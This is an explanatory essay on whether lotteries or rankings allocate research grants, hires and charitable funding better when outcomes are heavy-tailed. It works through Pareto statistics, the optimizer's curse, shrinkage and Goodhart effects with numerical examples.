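# Lotteries and Rankings for Allocating Scarce Resources When Outcomes Are Heavy-Tailed

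## Scarce places, skewed outcomes and uncertain forecasts

Ranking and drawing lots are two ways to allocate a resource when more candidates qualify than can receive it. A funder who ranks scores every candidate and works down the list until the money runs out, while one who draws lots leaves some or all of the choice to chance. In the simplest case, n candidates compete for k places, with k smaller than n. Each candidate has a score before the decision and an outcome that the funder sees only later, sometimes decades later. The dispute is over whether a lottery can ever do better than ranking by expected impact, the average outcome of funding a candidate given what the funder knows at the time.

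*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists scientific funding, hiring, school admissions and startup investment as areas where the problem arises. It also arises in charitable giving, since a donor with a fixed budget can support only a few charities. Lucius Caviola and colleagues found in 2020 that lay people think charities differ only modestly in cost-effectiveness, while experts think the differences are much larger (the paper is in the reading list of the EA Forum page *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*). Most of the debate has been about research grants, partly because several funders already award some of their money by lottery.

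### Four rules for eight proposals and two grants

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) compares selection rules on a small example with eight proposals and two grants. Suppose a panel gives the proposals the scores 1 to 8, one each. Proposal i is the one with score i, and its selection probability, π_i, is its chance of winning a grant. The eight probabilities add up to two under any rule, because the funder awards exactly two grants.

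Top-k ranking funds the k highest-scoring proposals, here 8 and 7. A uniform lottery gives every eligible proposal the same chance, here two in eight. In a partial lottery, reviewers accept or reject some proposals and a draw decides among the rest. The panel might fund proposal 8 outright, reject proposals 1 to 5 and toss a coin between 6 and 7. A weighted lottery keeps every proposal in the draw but gives higher-scoring ones a higher chance. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, call theirs a biased lottery. The simplest version makes the chance proportional to the score. With two awards and scores that add up to 36, proposal 8 has a chance of 2 × 8/36, or 0.44.

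| Proposal (= score) | Top-k ranking | Uniform lottery | Partial lottery | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |

A funder can use an old method to draw exactly two winners from eight proposals with unequal chances. The funder lays eight segments end to end, each as long as one proposal's chance, to make a line of length two. The funder then picks a random point in the first unit of the line, marks a second point one unit further on, and funds the two proposals whose segments contain the points. No segment is longer than one, so no proposal can win twice.

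Many funders that use partial lotteries skip the automatic awards and draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If the panel rejects proposals 1 to 4 and draws two winners from the other four, the payline p (the share of applicants who get money) is 25 percent and the lottery line q (the share who qualify for the draw) is 50 percent. Each qualifier has a p/q chance of winning, or one half.

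A partial lottery of this type removes the fine distinction between the last winner and the first loser but creates another at the border of the pool. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, one extra point lifts proposal 5 into the pool with proposals 6 and 7. Its chance of winning rises from zero to one third, while the chance for each of the other two falls from one half to one third. Under the weighted lottery in the table, the same extra point would raise proposal 5's chance from 0.28 to 0.32.

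### The Pareto law

How much any of this matters depends on how far apart the outcomes lie. If the best proposal is worth a tenth more than the worst, a bad rule costs little. In many fields the gap is enormous. A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which very large values are common enough that a few cases make up much of the total, and the standard model of it is the Pareto law:

P(V exceeds v) = (m/v)^a, for v of at least m.

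V is the outcome, m is the smallest possible value, and a is the tail index, with a smaller index meaning a heavier tail. With a tail index of 1.5, doubling the threshold v divides the share of cases above it by about 2.8. This factor is the same at every height, whether v goes from 2m to 4m or from 1,000m to 2,000m, so huge values never become negligible as they do under a bell curve.

If outcomes follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index a, the mean is m × a/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The median, the value that half the cases exceed, is m × 2^(1/a). At a tail index of 1.5, the mean is 3 times the minimum, the median is only about 1.6 times the minimum, and about 81 percent of cases fall below the mean.

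The share of the total that the top cases hold takes one more step. Let f be the top fraction, say 0.01. Setting (m/v)^a equal to f shows that this group starts at the value m × f^(−1/a). Above any cutoff the Pareto law repeats itself with the cutoff as its new minimum, so the group's average is a/(a − 1) times the cutoff. Multiply that average by f, divide by the overall mean, and nearly everything cancels:

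share of the total held by the top fraction f = f^(1 − 1/a).

| Tail index a | Mean (in units of m) | Median (in units of m) | Cases below the mean | Share held by the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 70% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 75% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.59 | 81% | 21.5% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.88 | 93% | 66% |

From the first row to the last, the median rises from 1.26 to 1.88 while the mean rises from 1.5 to 11, so someone who knows the typical case still knows very little about the average.

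Real figures cover that whole range and more. Daniel and Todd's 2021 review of the evidence, *How much does performance differ between people*, found that in fields with heavy tails the top 1 percent account for between 4 percent and over 80 percent of the total. The high end is the market value of companies funded by Y Combinator, an American startup investor. The top 1 percent received 21 percent of world income in 2005, which is close to the 1.5 row. The most-cited 1 percent of scientists with long careers collect around 7 percent of citations, according to a model fitted to their records. In jobs like cooking, where the distribution of output looks like a bell curve, the top 1 percent produce 3.7 percent of the total.

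A heavy-tailed distribution therefore need not give the top few a large share of the total. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* illustrates this with log-normal distributions, which arise when many independent factors multiply together and which mathematicians count as heavy-tailed. In the commenter's simulation, the top 1 percent held 9.5 percent of the total when the logarithm of the outcome had a variance of 1, but only 1.28 percent when the variance was 0.01, which makes the distribution hard to tell from a bell curve. Daniel and Todd add that data rarely show whether a distribution is log-normal or Pareto, and they advise caution about any extrapolation beyond the observed range. The Pareto law is best treated here as a convenient model, with one parameter that controls how top-heavy the total is, because nobody has shown that grants or startups follow it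 exactly.

### Outcomes are not forecasts

All the figures so far describe outcomes, which the funder doesn't know when choosing. The funder has some information X about each candidate, which gives an expected impact E[V | X], the average of V among candidates with the same X. The distribution of expected impacts across candidates can differ from the distribution of outcomes. The two are identical if X predicts V perfectly, but if X has no bearing on V, every candidate has the same expected impact, however much their outcomes differ.

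A raffle makes this plain, and Daniel and Todd use one. A few people win a great deal and almost everyone else wins nothing, so winnings are extremely skewed. Suppose an observer knows how many tickets each person bought. That number correlates with winnings, and it is the best forecast available, but expected winnings are simply proportional to tickets. If ticket purchases follow a bell curve, so do expected winnings. More generally, if an outcome is the product of a measurable factor X and an independent factor L that nobody can measure, then

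E[V | X] = X × E[L].

L can produce all of the skew in outcomes, but it produces no differences in expected impact because it contributes the same constant to everyone's forecast.

Suppose again that there are eight candidates for two places, and that each outcome is a known quality factor times luck. Luck follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, so its mean is 3. The quality factors run from 1.00 to 1.07 in steps of 0.01, so expected impacts run from 3.00 to 3.21, a spread of 7 percent. Funding the top two yields a total impact of 6.39 on average, 3 percent more than the 6.21 from a uniform lottery. A funder who could see the outcomes in advance would get about 15. The top-ranked candidate has the best outcome of the eight about 13 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a candidate picked at random.

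If the two factors are swapped, quality follows the Pareto law, the funder can measure it exactly, and luck is the same for everyone. Outcomes are practically as skewed as before, and a statistician who saw only the outcomes would struggle to tell which world produced them. But ranking now yields about 14.5 on average, against 6 for a uniform lottery, so the case for careful selection is very strong in this second world, though there was almost none in the first.

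The claim that a few grants produce most of the value therefore supports neither more intensive selection nor a lottery. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, correctly applies this reasoning to hiring. It recommends spending heavily on advertising and selection where performance is both heavy-tailed and partly predictable, and treats selection as less important where output has thinner tails or is harder to predict.

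Science offers partial evidence on which of the two worlds is closer to the real one. In 2016, Sinatra and colleagues fitted a model that splits a paper's citations into an ability factor belonging to the scientist and a luck factor belonging to the paper. Daniel and Todd calculate from it that the luckiest 1 percent of papers hold 8.7 percent of the luck, whereas the ablest 1 percent of scientists hold 3.1 percent of the ability. Luck dominates for a single paper but averages out over a career of many papers, so differences in ability account for most of the differences in total citations. A funder is therefore nearer the first world when backing one project and nearer the second when backing a person for decades. The main sample consists of 2,887 physicists with long publication records, which leaves out those who gave up early.

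Daniel and Todd lean towards the second world for complex work. They reason that if success is the product of, say, a hundred independent factors and a funder can measure fifty of them, the product of those fifty will be heavy-tailed too. They call this conclusion debatable, and it depends on the funder measuring a good share of what matters. Investors' behaviour is consistent with some foresight. One commenter on Daniel and Todd's post argues that venture capitalists who could predict nothing would save effort by funding applicants by lot, and the commenter knows of none who do. This is evidence that investors believe they can predict outcomes, but they may overestimate their ability.

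### The claim for chance

Supporters of lotteries start from a picture of research like the one Sorzano and Pueche-Granados describe, in which rare and weakly predictable breakthroughs account for a disproportionate share of the influence. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that review panels are worst at ranking proposals near the funding cutoff, and it repeats a description of the present system as "a lottery without the benefits of randomness". If funders already run such a lottery, an open draw looks like a small change. A stronger claim is that a draw can produce more total impact than funding the k candidates with the highest expected impact.

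The strong form is false if taken literally, for one round of funding with correct scores. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who knows the probabilities can always do at least as well without randomising. Its appeal comes from cases where the score measures something other than expected impact, which happen easily when outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, half the candidates in a pool might be safe, each yielding 2 for certain, and the other half long shots whose outcomes follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5. A long shot's median outcome is 1.59, and it yields less than a safe candidate about 65 percent of the time. A reviewer who asks what will probably happen ranks every safe candidate above every long shot, and the funder gets 2 per grant. A uniform lottery over the whole pool gets 2.5 on average, because the long shots have a mean of 3. A commenter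 on *How much does performance differ between people* suggests more generally that a forecast that is good for most candidates but biased towards typical outcomes might do worse than a lottery.

Ranking the same pool by expected impact puts the long shots first and yields 3. The lottery does worse than this ranking but better than the other, even though both reviewers may know the same facts about the candidates. One can also argue for a lottery without changing the scores, by questioning the assumptions that the funder chooses only once, that scores take no time or money to produce, and that anyone can reliably estimate the probabilities of the outcomes.

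## Why no lottery beats a correct ranking by expected impact

A funder has one grant to give and three candidates, A, B and C, whose expected impacts it correctly knows to be 5, 3 and 1. Ranking gives the grant to A, for an expected impact of 5. A uniform lottery yields (5 + 3 + 1)/3, or 3. A lottery with chances proportional to the scores yields 5 × 5/9 + 3 × 3/9 + 1 × 1/9, or 3.89. Giving A a 99 percent chance and B a 1 percent chance yields 4.98. No lottery can yield more than 5, because its expected impact is a weighted average of 5, 3 and 1, and an average can't exceed its largest value.

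With two grants, the lottery averages over pairs. A and B together are worth 8, A and C are worth 6, and B and C are worth 4. A draw that picks these pairs with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent yields 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4, or 6.6, against 8 for funding A and B outright. For any number of candidates and places,

expected payoff of a lottery = sum over all groups S of q(S) × V(S), which is at most the largest V(S).

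Suppose a lottery funds k candidates, where q(S) is the chance that it picks exactly the group S and V(S) is the expected payoff from funding that group. The lottery's expected payoff is the average of V(S) weighted by q(S), so at least one group has an expected payoff as high as the lottery's. If payoffs add up across candidates, the best group is the k candidates with the highest expected impact, which is the group a correct top-k ranking picks.

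Because payoffs are additive, the loss can also be broken down by candidate. In the two-grant draw, A is selected with probability 0.8, B with 0.7 and C with 0.5. Ranking would select A and B with certainty, so C's 0.5 consists of 0.2 taken from A and 0.3 taken from B. Each unit of probability moved to C lowers expected impact by 4 if it comes from A and by 2 if it comes from B, so the total loss is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4, the gap between 8 and 6.6. Compared with a correct ranking, a lottery can only move probability from higher-ranked candidates to lower-ranked ones, and each unit moved lowers expected impact by the difference between the two candidates' expected impacts.

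Goldberg and colleagues, in their work on smooth lotteries, call this shortfall from top-k ranking the regret of a selection rule. If every candidate is worth between 0 and 1, the regret of a uniform lottery can reach k(1 − k/n). This happens when k candidates are worth 1 and the rest nothing, because ranking then yields k and the lottery yields k × k/n on average. With 10 grants and 100 candidates, the lottery would forgo 9 units of a possible 10. They also prove that any rule whose selection chances change only gradually with the scores must have some regret in the worst case. They still recommend such a rule, accepting the lost utility in exchange for stable chances.

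### A funder with a complete probability model

The value of funding two projects isn't always the sum of their separate values. Suppose A and B would study the same problem by the same method, so that funding both is worth 5.5 rather than 8. The best pair is now A and C, worth 6, and a funder who took the two highest scores would choose the wrong pair. A lottery still can't beat the best pair, because an average of V(S) can't exceed the largest V(S).

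Goldberg and colleagues prove the general version as Proposition 2.1 of their 2025 paper. In their model, a funder uses review data to rank proposals whose true quality nobody observes. The funder knows the joint probability distribution of reviews and true quality, and its utility can be any function of the chosen ranking and the true qualities. Choosing k winners is a special case. The proposition states that some deterministic rule, which always turns the same reviews into the same ranking, maximises expected utility.

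Once the reviews are in, the funder can work out the expected utility of every possible ranking of the proposals. The number of rankings is finite, so at least one has the highest expected utility. A lottery over rankings gets a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed the highest one. A funder who picks the best ranking for each possible set of reviews therefore does at least as well in expectation as the lottery whatever the reviews turn out to be, and so does at least as well on average across all possible reviews.

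The proposition holds for any utility function that doesn't depend on the chances themselves, so the funder may dislike risk, want variety, or care only about getting at least one breakthrough. A funder with the last of these aims should probably back projects that would fail for different reasons, but it can choose those projects without a lottery. The proposition doesn't cover a funder who thinks it good that everyone had a chance, whatever happened afterwards.

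The result is much older than its use in grant-making. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, explains it for decisions in general. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities of a mixed strategy, so a mixture is never worth more than its best component. With some extra mathematics, this also holds for infinitely many options. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who went further and held that for every randomised method there is "a nonrandomized way that yields better results from the same data", though finding it takes more thinking. The theorem shows only that some nonrandomised method does at least as well, and the extra thinking may take a lot of effort.

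### Uncertainty alone does not justify a draw

Funders often defend lotteries by pointing out that reviewers can't tell similar proposals apart. The Swiss National Science Foundation built its procedure on this idea. It assumes that reviewers score each proposal's true quality with some error, and it uses the scores to compute a best estimate and an interval for each proposal. The provisional funding line is the estimate for the k-th best proposal. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval lies above the line, rejects those whose whole interval lies below it, and draws lots among the rest.

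Proposition 2.1 applies under the foundation's own model, so the draw can't improve expected utility. Suppose two proposals compete for the last place, one with an estimate of 4.9 and an interval from 4.0 to 5.8, the other with an estimate of 4.7 and an interval from 3.5 to 5.9. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so a funder who picks the first will often be wrong. But the estimates already take this uncertainty into account. Choosing by coin flip would be wrong at least as often, and would yield 4.8 on average instead of 4.9.

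The loss is usually small when the draw covers only near-equals. In the foundation's data, its procedure accepts 28 percent of proposals outright and sends only 3.7 percent to the draw. When Goldberg and colleagues simulated reviews from the Swiss model, the Swiss lottery and a deterministic ranking by the model's adjusted scores performed about equally well. Ranking by the raw average of the reviewers' scores did much worse, because it doesn't correct for some reviewers being harsher than others.

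Since no lottery beats a correct ranking by expected impact, Goldberg and colleagues conclude that a case for lotteries has to rest on other grounds. Their method, MERIT, is for funders who have no probabilities they trust. They grant that a funder with a trustworthy model may choose by the model's estimates.

### Heavy tails, high variance and weak prediction

The proof holds whatever the shape of the distributions behind the 5, the 3 and the 1. Suppose B yields 3 for certain, while A's outcome follows a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5 and a mean of 5. A's variance is infinite, and A does worse than B about 59 percent of the time. Moving 0.1 of the probability from A to B still lowers expected impact by 0.2.

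Ranking still beats a lottery when prediction is weak, but by less. If a panel identifies the best of the three candidates 5 times in 100 and names one at random the other 95 times, following it yields 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 3, or 3.1, against 3 for the uniform lottery. That gain may not cover the cost of the panel. A panel with no skill does as well as the lottery. A panel does worse only if it picks weak candidates more often than chance would, in which case its ranking is wrong.

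The argument no longer favors ranking over a lottery when the tail index is 1 or less, because mean impact is then infinite. A 1 percent chance of funding a candidate with infinite mean impact has the same infinite expected payoff as funding that candidate for certain. All lotteries that might fund such a candidate tie, so expected impact can't be used to choose among them.

Infinite means are mostly a theoretical problem, since real outcomes have a ceiling, if only because the number of people to help is finite. With a tail index of exactly 1, a minimum of 1 and a ceiling of a million, the mean is 1 + ln(1,000,000), or about 14.8. With a ceiling of a billion, it is about 21.7. A candidate with twice the minimum has nearly twice the mean under either ceiling, so the two can be ranked, although their exact means depend on a guess about the ceiling.

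### Ties

If A and B are both worth 5, the funder can split the chance between them in any way and still get 5. A lottery among tied candidates therefore does as well as ranking but no better. Icard notes that some writers, including Leibniz, doubted that exact ties ever occur, because a closer look would always reveal some difference.

For a funder, near-ties matter more. A coin toss between candidates worth 5.00 and 4.98 loses 0.01 in expected impact compared with choosing the better one. In general, a draw loses less per place than the gap between the best and worst candidates in the pool. A funder who has another reason to draw lots, such as avoiding a long argument over the last place, can often do so with almost no loss of expected impact.

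### The best rule has to be available

The proof compares a lottery with the best deterministic choice, and someone who can't make that choice may do better by choosing at random than by using any deterministic rule still available. Icard's example is a driver who passes 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign, driving through carries a one-in-ten risk of a fine that costs 20 units. Stopping wears out the car, and K stops cost 1.1 to the power K in total. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through 3 times, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow this plan. The only fixed rules available to that driver are always stopping, which costs 28.1, and always driving through, which has an expected cost of 70. Driving through each sign with probability one in ten has an expected cost of 27.4, which is lower than either fixed rule but still higher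 than the best plan.

Randomising can also help when someone else reacts to the rule. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player should randomise if their opponent will learn their strategy in advance. *In Defense of Randomization* applies a similar idea to statistics. A person deciding alone can't do better by randomising than by making the best fixed decision, but a decision-maker who relies on a researcher to choose a sample does best to insist on a random one.

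### Models in which random strategies win

Several published models nonetheless show random choice doing better than choice by merit in promotions, parliaments, financial trading and science funding. Max Daniel spent about 90 hours reviewing this literature to learn when a donor should choose recipients at random, and he reported his findings on the Effective Altruism Forum. He judged each strategy by its expected value before the decision, and by that standard most of the claims for random choice didn't hold up.

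Some of the papers only show faults in ranking. The top-scored option tends to do worse than its score predicts (the optimiser's curse), and it often isn't the best one. Daniel replies that neither fault justifies a lottery unless some other option has a higher expected value, and these papers gave no reason to think one does.

In other papers, the lottery is compared with a weak alternative or wins on a measure other than expected value. Both are true of the simulation in *Talent vs Luck* (2018), by Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda. It follows 1,000 people with normally distributed talent through 40-year careers. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital. Lucky events multiply the capital of people with the talent to use them, and unlucky events reduce it. A funder hands out money every five years, 80,000 units in all. The simulation measures success by the percentage of highly talented people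 who finish with more than 10 units.

| Who gets the money | Talented people who finish above their starting capital |
|---|---|
| Everyone, in equal shares | 98.1% |
| A random half | 97.1% |
| A random quarter | 87.7% |
| A random tenth | 66.7% |
| The most successful half | 61.2% |
| The most successful quarter | 45.3% |
| The most successful tenth | 34.8% |
| Nobody | 30.5% |

Random draws do far better here than funding past winners, and equal shares, which involve no chance, do better still. Daniel also objects that the measure ignores how much anyone gains. A person who goes from 10 units to 11 counts for as much as the luckiest person in 100 runs, who reached 40,960. The measure is therefore close to the worst possible one for a funder who expects a few outcomes to make up most of the total. It also gives almost no credit for money that goes to people already above 10, as the most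 successful usually are.

Even in this model, choosing the most successful person finds more talent on average than a uniform draw. That person's talent averages 0.667 across runs, compared with 0.6 for the whole population.

The same weakness appears in *The Peter Principle Revisited* (Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo, 2009). In its model, random promotion improves a firm's efficiency by 1 or 2 percent, while a fixed rule improves it by 9 percent or more under each of the model's two assumptions. Daniel thinks better of the philosopher Shahar Avin's simulations of science funding, which test lotteries against rules that a funder might reasonably use, but he adds that these rules are short-sighted or explore very little, and that a better one might exist.

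Other defences of lotteries openly aim at something besides total impact. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. On this view, people can have claims to a good, for instance because they need or deserve it. A slightly stronger claim shouldn't completely override a slightly weaker one, so everyone with a claim should get a chance in proportion to its strength. If the scores of 5, 3 and 1 measured claims as well as impact, this would be the weighted lottery that yields 3.89, and fairness would reduce expected impact by 1.11.

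Jain and colleagues also make an argument from uncertainty that Proposition 2.1 doesn't address. If many employers use the same scoring model, its mistakes affect the same people every time. A lottery doesn't reduce the expected number of mistakes, but it can stop them from excluding the same person everywhere.

Daniel concedes that lotteries can have a higher expected value than some fixed rules that aren't obviously bad, even if deciding takes no time or money. In the models he read, lotteries did well when the options were equally good in expectation, when drawing lots led to more exploration than the alternatives, or when a choice had later effects that were hard to foresee. Outside the models, he accepts that lotteries can counter a bias against novel ideas, spread money where extra funding brings diminishing returns, save work for funders and applicants, and settle decisions when people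 can't agree on how to make them. He finds the case strongest for large public science funders and remains unsure whether a lottery would improve any particular charitable grant programme.

His practical advice is to use lotteries as a benchmark. If a draw beats the current procedure, the funder should find out why and then try to design a third rule that beats both. The averaging proof guarantees that some rule does at least as well as the lottery, but not that anyone can find it at a reasonable cost. In the meantime, a funder whose panel does worse than a draw may be better off using the draw.

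### What the proof assumes

The scores put the candidates in the correct order of expected impact. The funder chooses only once, so nothing learned from this round's winners can improve a later round. Ranking takes no money or time that could have gone to the work itself. The funder trusts the probabilities behind the scores enough to choose by expected impact.

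## When the ranking itself is wrong

A ranking does worse than a uniform lottery only if the candidates it puts at the top are worth less, on average, than the whole pool. Purely random error seldom causes this, because it doesn't favour weak candidates as a group. The usual cause is error that follows a pattern, and someone who knows the pattern can often correct the scores.

### Forecasts of the typical outcome

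Suppose option A yields 2 for certain, while option B yields 1 with probability 0.99 and 500 with probability 0.01. B's median outcome is 1, but its expected impact is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500, or 5.99. A reviewer who ranks by the median picks A, which turns out better 99 times in 100, and the funder gets 2 per grant. An even draw between the two averages (2 + 5.99)/2, or about 4, per grant. A reviewer who ranks by the mean picks B, and the funder averages 5.99 per grant.

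This is the bias towards typical outcomes that the forum commenter on Daniel and Todd's post warned about. It does no harm when all the candidates' distributions have the same shape. If every candidate follows a Pareto law with the same tail index, for example, the mean and the median are both fixed multiples of the minimum, so they rank the candidates in the same order. But when the tails differ, the median can favor the wrong candidate. Suppose one candidate has a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.1, which gives a median of 1.88 and a mean of 11. Another has a minimum of 1.6 and a tail index of 3, which gives a median of 2.02 and a mean of 2.4. Ranking by median selects the second candidate, with an expected impact of 2.4, while a coin toss would give 6.7 and ranking by mean would give 11.

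A funder can repair such a ranking by asking reviewers how likely a very large success is and how large it would be. The answers can be rough. B is the better choice whenever 1 + 499p is more than 2, where p is the chance of the large outcome, so a reviewer who puts p above about 0.2 percent gets the order right. The true chance is 1 percent, so a reviewer could underestimate it almost fivefold and still rank B first.

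Funders are slow to learn from experience that a median ranking is wrong. A funder who backs 100 candidates like B has a 37 percent chance of seeing no big success, and would then have a total of 100 units, compared with 200 from 100 candidates like A. The chance of seeing no big success falls below 1 percent after 500 grants, but few programmes make that many comparable grants and follow them all up.

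Reviewers can also overestimate a long shot's chance of success. If B's chance is really 0.1 percent, its mean is only 1.5, and a reviewer who believes the chance is 1 percent will wrongly choose B. When reviewers rank many long shots, those whose chances they overestimate most rise to the top.

### Scores of unequal reliability

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when estimates are right on average. Let v be the estimates and μ the true expected impacts. The funder chooses candidate k, and the best candidate is really m. The estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m, or the funder would have chosen m, and the true value of k is no higher than that of m. It follows that

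μ_k − v_k is at most μ_m − v_m.

When estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so the chosen candidate tends to be worth less than its estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this short version of the proof.

The top-ranked option can fall well short of its estimate. If three options are all worth nothing and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction, three options spaced one standard deviation apart have an expected disappointment of 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper.

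None of this favours a lottery. In the same three-option case, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random pick. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) likewise describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will deliver, and notes that the choice itself may be perfectly good.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the funder knew beforehand, which pulls high estimates down. Statisticians call this shrinkage. When true values and errors both follow bell curves,

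shrunken score = pool average + w × (score − pool average),

where w is the variance of true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. If every score is equally reliable, w is the same for everyone and the order doesn't change. If some scores are noisier than others, it can.

Suppose the pool averages 5 and its true values have a variance of 4. Candidate A, in a new field that reviewers find hard to judge, scores 9 with an error variance of 9. Candidate B scores 8 with an error variance of 1. A's w is 4/13, so its score shrinks to 6.2. B's w is 4/5, so its score shrinks only to 7.4. Ranking by raw score selects A and yields 6.2 on average, while ranking by shrunken score selects B and yields 7.4. A coin toss between the two yields 6.8, but it does this well only because it is limited to two candidates with high raw scores. A draw over the whole pool would yield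 5, less than the raw ranking.

A raw ranking can also do worse than a draw over everyone when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first box's estimate, 50, is exact. Each of the other nine estimates is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of those boxes actually hold 45 coins. Choosing the highest estimate, 60, yields 45 coins, while a uniform draw yields 45.5 on average and the exact box yields 50.

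The chooser can infer from the estimates that the nine boxes are nearly alike. The estimates have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 66, so nearly all of the spread is noise. Shrinking the estimate of 60 with those figures gives about 49, just under the exact value of 50.

Shrunken scores do at least as well as raw ones on average because a candidate's shrunken score is its expected impact given the scores, so choosing the highest follows the correct ranking described in the previous section. But this argument depends on the right assumptions about the pool. Someone who assumes that true values vary far more than they do will set w close to 1 and return to the raw ranking. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people's prior beliefs are usually too spread out in this way, so some over-optimism remains after the correction.

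A funder can check how much over-optimism remains by having a second, independent panel score the winners. The second panel's errors did not affect which ones won, so the average drop from the first set of scores to the second measures the remaining over-optimism.

### Heavy-tailed error

The shrinkage formula assumes bell curves. If some errors are enormous, an extreme score may carry almost no information about the candidate. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out when this happens. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They had in mind AI systems trained to earn high ratings, but the theorem applies to any score that is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X. The exact conditions appear in a later paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*:

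- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors passes a very high threshold about twice as often as a single error does.
- The tail of V is much lighter than the tail of X. For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(V exceeds t)/P(X exceeds t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average true value of candidates who score above t falls back to the population average as t rises. If both tails follow Pareto laws, the last condition requires the tail index of value to exceed the tail index of error by more than 1. For example, an error index of 1.5 meets this condition if the value index is above 2.5.

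The result comes from how quickly extreme values become rarer. Under a bell curve, a value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being above 5, whereas under a Pareto law with a tail index of 1.5, a value above 4 has a 72 percent chance of being above 5. When errors follow such a Pareto law, a very large error is hardly rarer than a large one, so an extreme score most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with one huge error.

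To illustrate the effect, suppose nine in ten candidates are worth 1 and one in ten is worth 5, so the average is 1.4. Each candidate's score is their worth plus an error. The error follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5 in one version, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 in the other.

| Share of candidates funded | Average value, heavy-tailed error | Average value, bell-curve error |
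|---|---|---|
| Everyone, or a random draw | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Top 18% | 3.22 | 2.31 |
| Top 4.2% | 1.85 | 3.26 |
| Top 1.3% | 1.55 | 3.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.42 | 4.60 |

With bell-curve errors, a choosier funder always does better. With heavy-tailed errors, the funder does best at a moderate cutoff, and loses almost all of its advantage over a lottery if it funds only the top 0.1 percent. Selecting on the score is still never worse than choosing at random if errors are independent of value, a result Kwa and Thomas set as an exercise. A lottery can therefore at best match the ranking's results here, while saving the cost of scoring.

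A repaired ranking still does far better than either. In the heavy-tailed version, every candidate worth 5 scores at least 6, and most of them score between 6 and 7. About 8 percent of all candidates score in that range, and their average worth is 4.1. A funder with few grants should choose from this group and pass over the candidates who score 50 or 100, or at least review them again.

That repair requires knowing the shape of the errors. Another is to use the median of several independent reviews. The median of three scores is far too high only if at least two of the scores are. The probability of that is about 3 × P(X exceeds t)², so the tail index doubles from 1.5 to 3. In the example, the top 1.3 percent by median score average about 3.0, compared with 1.55 when ranked by a single score. Averaging the three scores helps much less because one very large error still pulls the average up.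 The tail index stays at 1.5, and an extreme error becomes only about 42 percent less likely.

Using the middle of three reviewers' scores can miss a breakthrough that only one of them recognizes. Kwa and colleagues warn of a similar problem with capping rewards, since a trading program rewarded equally for large and huge gains has no incentive to pursue the huge ones.

If value has the heavier tail, the result reverses and top-k ranking works well. Suppose value has a tail index of 1.5 and error an index of 3, both with a minimum of 1. Values above 100 occur once in 1,000 candidates and errors above 100 once in a million, so nearly every score far above 100 is due to high value. Kwa and Thomas also prove that if the error has tails as thin as a bell curve's and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected candidates rises without limit as the cutoff rises.

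Between these cases, a ranking can be worth following even when most of its top picks are mistakes. With an error index of 1.5 and a value index of 2, errors above 100 are ten times as common as values above 100, so about ten in every eleven top scorers are mistakes. The other one is worth about 200 on average, which brings the group's average to about 20, compared with 2 for a lottery over the pool. A funder who looked only at how often its top picks succeeded would think the scores nearly useless.

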